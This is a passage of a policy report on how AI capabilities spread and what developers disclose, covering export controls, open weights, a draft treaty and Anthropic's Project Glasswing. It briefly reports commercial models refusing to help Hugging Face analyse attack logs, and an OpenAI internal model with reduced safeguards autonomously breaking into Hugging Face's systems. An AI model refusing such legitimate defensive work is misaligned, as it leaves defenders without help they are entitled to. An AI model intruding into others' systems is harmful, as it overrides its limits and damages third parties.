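The US board met again in March and reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts and hearing from the authors. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for full publication of Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the data could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains.

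The Dutch government used compulsion, telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence under European dual-use rules to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He threatened to send it without one but eventually applied and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. Erasmus later challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the courts never settled whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

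The American request delayed publication by several months. It was much more demanding than the NSA's review, because the researchers would have had to keep their methods from the public indefinitely while sharing them with specialists around the world. The delay was possible because two journals controlled when most readers would see the papers. When an AI researcher posts a preprint, there is no editor whom officials could ask for a delay, but if the researcher works at a large AI company, officials can ask the employer.

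### What AI companies now withhold

Employers have been tightening control over publication for their own reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

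The AI industry has come to see the transformer paper as a warning against publishing. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told 许 (2026), for the China Science Daily report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, that Google patented parts of the design but nobody paid Google for using it. Another researcher, Nur Ahmed, compared AI with the drug industry, where patents protect a company that publishes its findings. An AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance.

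The same report describes a July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues. The preprint covers all 317 AI companies that had been "unicorns", private firms worth more than $1 billion, between 1998 and 2025. The team counted papers and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at one of the companies. More than half had none. Together, the 317 companies produced about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI accounted for almost 40 per cent of the citations in the data, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

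These figures somewhat overstate how little AI companies disclose. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their models, and it did not cover publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face considers the choice between a journal and a blog less important than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims.

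Companies still announce results that advertise their models. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. He did so in a tweet, without a preprint (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). Mathematicians can check a counterexample without knowing anything about how Anthropic trained the model. Defenders, too, often learn about new capabilities from an impressive result with no explanation of how the developer achieved it.

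Commercial secrecy can also hide findings that defenders would want. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

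Some of the secrecy does concern safety. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had come to doubt that the companies' strongest unreleased models would be safe to release (summarised in Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates.

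Outsiders can partly tell the motives apart by what a company withholds and from whom. A company worried about misuse has reason to withhold details of a dangerous skill, warn defenders who could act on the warning, and publish more once they have. Anthropic did roughly this with its lattice result. A company worried about competitors also keeps harmless training methods secret, and has little reason to tell defenders anything. Either motive can keep a dangerous method secret, since hiding it from a rival also hides it from a hostile government. But a company that keeps a method secret for profit may publish or sell it as soon as that becomes more profitable, however dangerous it is.

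### Where the norm still holds

The norm of publication remains strong in universities because careers still depend on it. Open-weight developers also release a great deal. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adaptations of earlier ones. The Chinese developer of the Qwen models released a new family of models in February 2026, along with instructions for running them and compressed versions for ordinary computers. DeepSeek, also Chinese, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and a peer-reviewed paper on its training in *Nature* that September, but did not release the training data.

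Companies that release open weights have commercial reasons to do so. Free weights attract users and outside programmers, which matters most to a company trying to catch up. A company that takes the lead may decide, as OpenAI did after GPT-2, that it has more to gain from selling access.

The claim that researchers' norms favour publication is now weak for the leading closed companies, where many researchers may still want to publish but managers decide. Strict publication rules may drive staff away. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) cites the data firm Zeki, whose researchers think DeepMind's rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. The rules can't fully explain the departures, because 25 per cent of the people who left in the preceding year went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, which also keep their training methods secret. Another 21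 per cent went to Meta. Departing researchers take what they learned with them, even though DeepMind can delay a paper for six months.

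## How AI knowledge spreads despite restrictions, and how fast

Rivals usually catch up with a leading AI developer, even if it stops publishing and keeps its model weights on its own servers. How long this takes and who gains the capability first matter to defenders. A restriction that holds for a year may give a software maker time to repair its products, but if attackers evade it within a month, it may do little except keep a useful tool from the software maker.

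### Ways around a restriction

A capability spreads most simply when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this release put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American laboratory. The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights can be short or absent. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, while Meta released Llama 3.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss each on the day it was announced.

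R1 may also be an example of independent rediscovery. OpenAI introduced a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and published a paper explaining its training method. Official secrecy doesn't prevent rediscovery either. Staff at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics had reinvented it by 1977.

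In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation that requires only hosted access to the model being copied. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable assistant called Alpaca, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek itself used distillation to make six smaller versions of R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the count is right, it does not show how much of those companies' progress came from Claude.

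Employees take their knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs, and California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. All eight authors of Google's transformer paper had left the company by 2023, and one of them co-founded Sakana, the Japanese company that later advertised its freedom from American export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. A few departures can therefore transfer a great deal of knowledge.

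Some knowledge gets out through leaks and theft. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

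Open release is by far the best documented of these routes because it happens in public. A company may never discover that someone has stolen its weights, and may prefer to keep quiet if it does. But it has an incentive to publicize distillation, because blaming a rival's success on copying makes its own lead look more secure.

### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Developers behind the leaders would eventually reach older capabilities even without leaks or copying, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of computing operations required to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million in a year and less than $4 million in three, even if chips became no cheaper. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers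 estimate that the transformer alone cut the requirement about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The cost of running a trained model has fallen even faster. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This helps people who use models far more than people who want to train their own.

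Cheaper training spreads existing AI capabilities to more developers, but it does not by itself close the gap with the leaders, because the largest spenders still tend to find new capabilities first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a capability that only the richest could afford before. The performance effect lets each developer get a better model for the same money. If efficiency triples in a year, a laboratory with $1 million can train a model that would have cost $3 million a year earlier, which other laboratories have probably already built. A company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $3 billion, which perhaps nobody has built.

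The performance effect may be larger than this example implies. Scher cites a 2025 finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important algorithmic improvements help more at some scales of training than at others. If an improvement helps mainly in very large training runs, a small laboratory can read the paper and gain little from it.

For defenders, the distinction means that the largest developers can give early warning of what others will have later. But having better models than attackers may not be enough. If last year's best model can break into a hospital's network, the hospital is in danger once criminals have that model, even if the leading developers have since built better ones.

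### How long the lag is

Researchers usually measure the diffusion lag by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model that performs about as well. The most recent figures for hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. Commey reports that in July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

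The research institute Epoch AI measures general ability instead, with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated a lag of about a year, but it used different methods, so comparing the two estimates doesn't reliably show how much the gap narrowed. The three-month estimate doesn't contradict AISI's longer one, because an open model can catch up in general knowledge and mathematics before it catches up in hacking. None of these figures applies to biological weapons, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

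Test scores can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers may tune a model to familiar kinds of question, and short tasks are poor evidence of whether it can carry out a long attack. In July's government tests on browser flaws, for example, Kimi K3 led the open-weight models but never achieved the most serious outcome. AISI has tested long attacks on only a handful of cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising break-ins), and considers this evidence weaker than the results from its 70 narrower tasks. Few people may be able to run a model even if they can download it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3.

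In other ways, the lag overstates how much time defenders have. An attacker who can get past a hosted model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one. Attackers can also make up for some of a cheap model's weakness by having it make more attempts. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range, using 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and Commey cautions that real computing costs may differ. They also leave out the attacker's labour and the work of getting access to a target.

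As of late 2026, four to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of how long an open model with comparable hacking ability will take to appear, but it is much less reliable for predicting when a particular gang or intelligence service will have that ability.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey's model deals with that second question, how long others would need to obtain an adequate substitute if a laboratory withheld an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The wait is a random time, T_S for sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, and T_D for ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer software maintainers. The substitute may come by any route, including theft, distillation or a foreign release.

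Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, written λ_S for the attackers and λ_D for the defenders. A rate of 2 per year means an average wait of half a year. The probability that a group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If immediate release would give the group a capability worth q, release adds only q·e^(−λt) to what the group could expect to have by time t without release.

The model's main result is that withholding gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D. The model counts earlier time as more valuable, but this does not change the condition. The table applies the formula at one year. The first and third rows are Commey's examples, and the second row changes the third by making the AI model equally useful to both sides.

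| Case | Average wait, attackers | Average wait, defenders | Have a substitute after a year | Added by release, attackers | Added by release, defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have few other routes | 5 years | 8 months | 18% of attackers, 78% of defenders | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers have many other routes | 6 months | 2 years | 86% of attackers, 39% of defenders | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| The same, but the model is five times as useful to attackers | 6 months | 2 years | 86% of attackers, 39% of defenders | 0.68 | 0.61 |

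In the first case, withholding mostly delays attackers, because most defenders would soon have found something similar. In the second, it mostly delays defenders. The third case has the same waiting times as the second, but release now helps attackers slightly more, because the model is so much more useful to them.

The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who would not bother to steal or distill anything. Their rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. Withholding works best against this group, and a policy that mostly delays defenders relative to spies may still be right if it denies access to thousands of amateurs.

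Commey also compared four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before a public release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Controlled access came out best in 32.3 per cent of cases when Commey widened the range and in 7.7 per cent when Commey narrowed it.

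The main result depends on two rates that nobody has measured. The model also treats each group's search as independent, though a single leak could give every group what it is looking for at once. The model is more useful as a list of what a government should find out before restricting an AI model than as an argument for or against the restriction.

Restrictions on AI models can delay defenders, as one incident shows. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later identified the main source of the attack as one of its own internal research models, which was being tested with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team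 finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

### China's policy on open releases

The American government can order an American company to withhold a model, but not a company in Hangzhou. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services likewise apply inside the country, and China cannot recall copies of models that people abroad have downloaded.

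The Chinese government could, however, stop its own companies from releasing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) made this point in August 2026 and inferred that officials had not considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases attract users, help start-ups find investors, and suit companies that lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next model.

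In a speech in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two, though some observers took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors the domestic internet closely. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Reuters reported the same month that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

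On 16 October China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry explained the draft in answers to reporters that appeared in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI would be on the prohibited list, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. The draft treats other ways of sharing AI more leniently:

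- Open-source release of AI technology would qualify for a nearly automatic licence.
- Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt.
- Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without the developer needing a licence.
- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, with easier licensing where the Chinese company keeps control of the servers.

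The American order of June 2026 cut off hosted access, which China's draft deliberately does not restrict. Both governments exempt what is already public. Much may depend on whether Chinese officials treat a general model that can write malicious code as prohibited technology, because an automatic licence would not allow anyone to export prohibited technology.

Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account told AI companies to carry on with their commercial plans "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). The public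 comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The short lag that AISI measured depends partly on Chinese policy, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If Beijing stopped those releases, the rest of the world might wait much longer for an open equivalent of the best closed models. The current speed of diffusion shows that Washington cannot control what Chinese companies publish, but not that governments in general can't control publication.

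### The case that governments could do much more

AI depends on hardware as well as information. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Gomes cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips. Data centres with more than 100,000 are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use.

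A developer's staff also learn things they can't fully explain in a paper, such as which ideas will still work in a larger experiment and how to keep a huge training run from failing. In 2025 David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model. If so few people are essential, governments can watch them or pay them to stay. Recent methods can remain secret for months if the people who know them keep quiet, and that delay may matter.

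A treaty could restrict all of this at once, including research. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in November 2025 because they believe that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed, and monitor runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level.

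The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine those limits. If the number of operations needed to train a model falls threefold a year, 16 chips that take two years to train a model today could train it in about eight months after one year of progress and in less than three months after two. Countries would have to prohibit work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Medical and other specialised AI could continue.

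To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. The treaty's council could send inspectors to a suspected site only by consensus, and the country would have to admit them within 24 hours of the decision. The June 2026 paper on verification adds that inspectors could review the training code on declared clusters for unreported methods, since people who made a secret discovery would still want a large cluster to exploit it. Scher thinks this could keep forbidden ideas out of the largest data centres even if inspectors never found the laboratory that produced them.

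A treaty to limit AI development is a serious answer to the claim that the spread of AI knowledge is unstoppable. It would only have to prevent people from using that knowledge to build a much more capable model, which is easier than keeping every secret because building the model takes so many chips.

### What the treaty's proponents concede

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. AsiaOne reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is a small start, far short of admitting each other's inspectors to commercial laboratories. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face First Amendment obstacles.

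The draft treaty does not try to recover weights that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded its upper training limit, and many of them were open. The treaty would forbid people to retrain such models heavily but could not stop anyone from using them as they are, so it would come too late to contain capabilities that open models already have.

Small research projects could also escape the treaty's restrictions. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and many important innovations have needed far fewer. A laboratory could do such work on chips the treaty lets it keep unmonitored. A few researchers might also find an approach that needs far less computing than today's methods, and the limits on chips would then no longer protect anyone.

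Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI is making it worse. Until recently a covert project needed skilled people, who can defect or talk. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A government with enough hidden chips and a copy of a capable model would then need few human researchers. Such a project could use smuggled chips. Gomes reports that in December 2025 American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

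Scher and colleagues, who support the treaty, estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years.

### Delay and denial

Restrictions can keep a capability from others indefinitely only if they close every important route to it in every country that could train an equivalent model. No government can do that alone, and the one detailed plan for governments to do it together depends on inspections that neither leading country has accepted. Keeping a capability from particular groups is more realistic. For example, a small gang that cannot afford 64 chips may be unable to run the largest open models for years, until a smaller model matches them.

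A restriction that only delays the spread of knowledge protects people only if defenders finish their repairs in the meantime. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they will. If a developer gives selected defenders a model a year before releasing it, and they need two years on average to put protection in place while attackers need three months on average to find a substitute, the defenders finish first only 11 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would barely change that figure, because attackers would usually find a substitute before the release. If defenders instead need about five months and attackers about a year, a six-month head start is enough about 60 per cent of the time. A government that can't make a restriction last longer may therefore still improve protection considerably by helping software makers produce and install patches faster.

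## What developers disclose, by choice and by law

Software makers can use a delay in the spread of a capability only if they know the capability exists. The company that trained the model usually knows first, and much of what it tells defenders is voluntary. Laws in California and the European Union now compel some disclosure, but they rarely require developers to warn the people whose software is at risk.

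### How defenders hear of a new capability

A developer usually publishes a system card, or model card, with each important model, describing its test results and safeguards. Developers also publish threat reports on how criminals or spies have misused a model, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of 2025. If a model finds a flaw in somebody's software, its developer can warn the software's maker privately. Developers can also let selected defenders use a model before anyone else.

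Anyone can read a system card, but developers often publish it on the same day that attackers can start using the model. They publish threat reports after an attack. The maker of a flawed product learns from a private warning what to fix, but little about what else the model could find. Defenders learn the most from early access, but the fewest of them get it.

The developer also decides what goes into a card. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said it reports the outsiders' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant".

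### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used most of these channels for its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had already tried working with a single vendor, Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed at that severity in all of 2025.

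The public first heard of Mythos through a draft blog post that leaked from a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned that models would soon exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave it only to selected defenders. Eleven other organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use, and said it would donate $4 million to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos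 Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic described a few flaws that software makers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code computed from the written details. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they produce the same code.

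In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real flaws, but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

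Repairs were much slower. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to design patches. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and 97 had been patched, according to its dashboard as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

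Many of those 5,087 reports were recent, so the low share patched overall proves little. The May reports are more informative, because Anthropic's 90-day deadline for them had passed by late August. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May, about 60 per cent of the May reports still had no known patch in November. Some of the reports may have been false alarms, and makers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, makers evidently did not fix a large share of these flaws promptly, despite the early warning.

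Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for publishing details of the software flaws Claude discovers. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish details of serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and of others after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. The policy allows a 14-day extension for a maker that is close to a fix. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

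### Who got in and who did not

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other companies will have similar models within six to twelve months. Giving priority to widely used software makes sense when places are scarce, but it leaves a small hospital waiting for patches from its suppliers.

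Some public agencies also had to wait for access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April CISA had received a briefing from Anthropic but had no access to the model, although the National Security Agency was already using it. In June, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA had received the model, but that the White House had not set clear rules for using it.

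Defenders without access to the model often learned about it second-hand. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency-services office (Cal OES), took part of its account of Anthropic's description of the model from the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The European Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 28 April. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) adds that Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England but had given eurozone banks no equivalent briefing. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* attributes the exclusion to European regulation, because placing such a model on the EU market would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny. That motive is plausible, but the Commission's spokesman cited unresolved cybersecurity concerns instead. Reports conflict on when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access. Techzine's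 *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, citing Bloomberg's sources, described it as joining Glasswing around the start of June, while LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reported that it was still negotiating on 18 June.

In April, CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group had gained access to Mythos without permission, despite Anthropic's vetting.

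Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the preview, and that OpenAI was choosing defenders for its own models in a similar way. Both companies were deciding which defenders would be ready first, and no public rules governed that choice despite its large consequences for the public. Anthropic has since opened access further. In August it put the preview's successor, Mythos 5, into a security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

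### Why a company discloses without being forced to

Anthropic had its own reasons to warn others about Mythos. The company uses much of the open-source software it scanned, and if rivals would soon have similar models, silence would not have protected that software for long. Glasswing also advertised the model to large customers, who would pay for it once their free credits ran out. A developer that surprises the government with a dangerous product also risks an order like the one in June 2026.

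Economists have a more general argument that would make disclosure laws almost unnecessary. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that sellers with good results will publish them, and that buyers will then assume the worst about any seller that stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

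Suppose three developers have tested how often their safeguards stop attempts to use their models for hacking. Aster's stop 90 per cent of attempts, Birch's 60 per cent and Cedar's 30 per cent. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they value a model at the score they expect it to have. Publishing a score is free, and nobody can publish a false one.

If all three stay silent, customers value each model at the average, 60. Aster scored 90, so it gains by publishing. Customers then know that the two silent developers scored 60 and 30, so they value each at 45. Birch scored 60, so it now gains by publishing too. Customers then know that Cedar scored 30 whether it publishes or not, so all three scores become known without any law.

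The result depends on developers losing little by publishing. Suppose each developer that publishes loses the equivalent of 20 points, because the details help its competitors. Aster still publishes, since it keeps 70. Birch would keep only 40, so it stays silent and is valued at 45. Cedar benefits, because customers can't tell it from Birch. If the loss rises to 40 points, nobody publishes. AI developers can lose a lot by publishing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

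Customers must also know that a silent developer is withholding a result. Suppose publishing is free again, but there are now six developers, two with each score, and only one of each pair has run the test. Customers can't tell which ones have. The tested developers with 90 and 60 publish. The silent group then contains the three untested developers and the tested one with 30, and its average score is 52.5. Customers judge the tested developer with 30 by that average, because they can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding its score or doesn't know it. Outsiders are usually in this position with an AI company, since they rarely know which tests it has run or what it left out of the card.

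Anthropic's hashes help a little with this, because they commit the company to findings it has not yet described. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders can't use the hashes to detect a finding that the company never listed. In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that the list was missing the one Mythos flaw identified in the launch announcement. It also noticed that the list showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had claimed 88 public advisories. The missing flaw was on the dashboard by November.

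Unravelling also requires an audience that the developer wants to please. If a company never sells a model, it has no customers who might think less of the model because of its silence. Even when a model is on sale, audiences may disagree about what counts as good news. Skill at finding flaws attracts a bank's security team but alarms a regulator, so neither can be sure whether a silent developer is hiding weakness or strength.

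### What the law compels

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to disclose the results of those assessments. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the two acts as part of a growing group of such laws. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information, mostly to regulators and to companies that build on the models rather than to the public.

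| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strictest duties | Training above 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Training above 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
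| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before the duties began have until August 2027 |

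SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of those risks by the time it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

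Giving a model to selected partners probably counts as making it available under SB 53, so the law may have required some of what Anthropic published about Mythos in April. The programme for defenders and the size of the model card went well beyond what the law requires.

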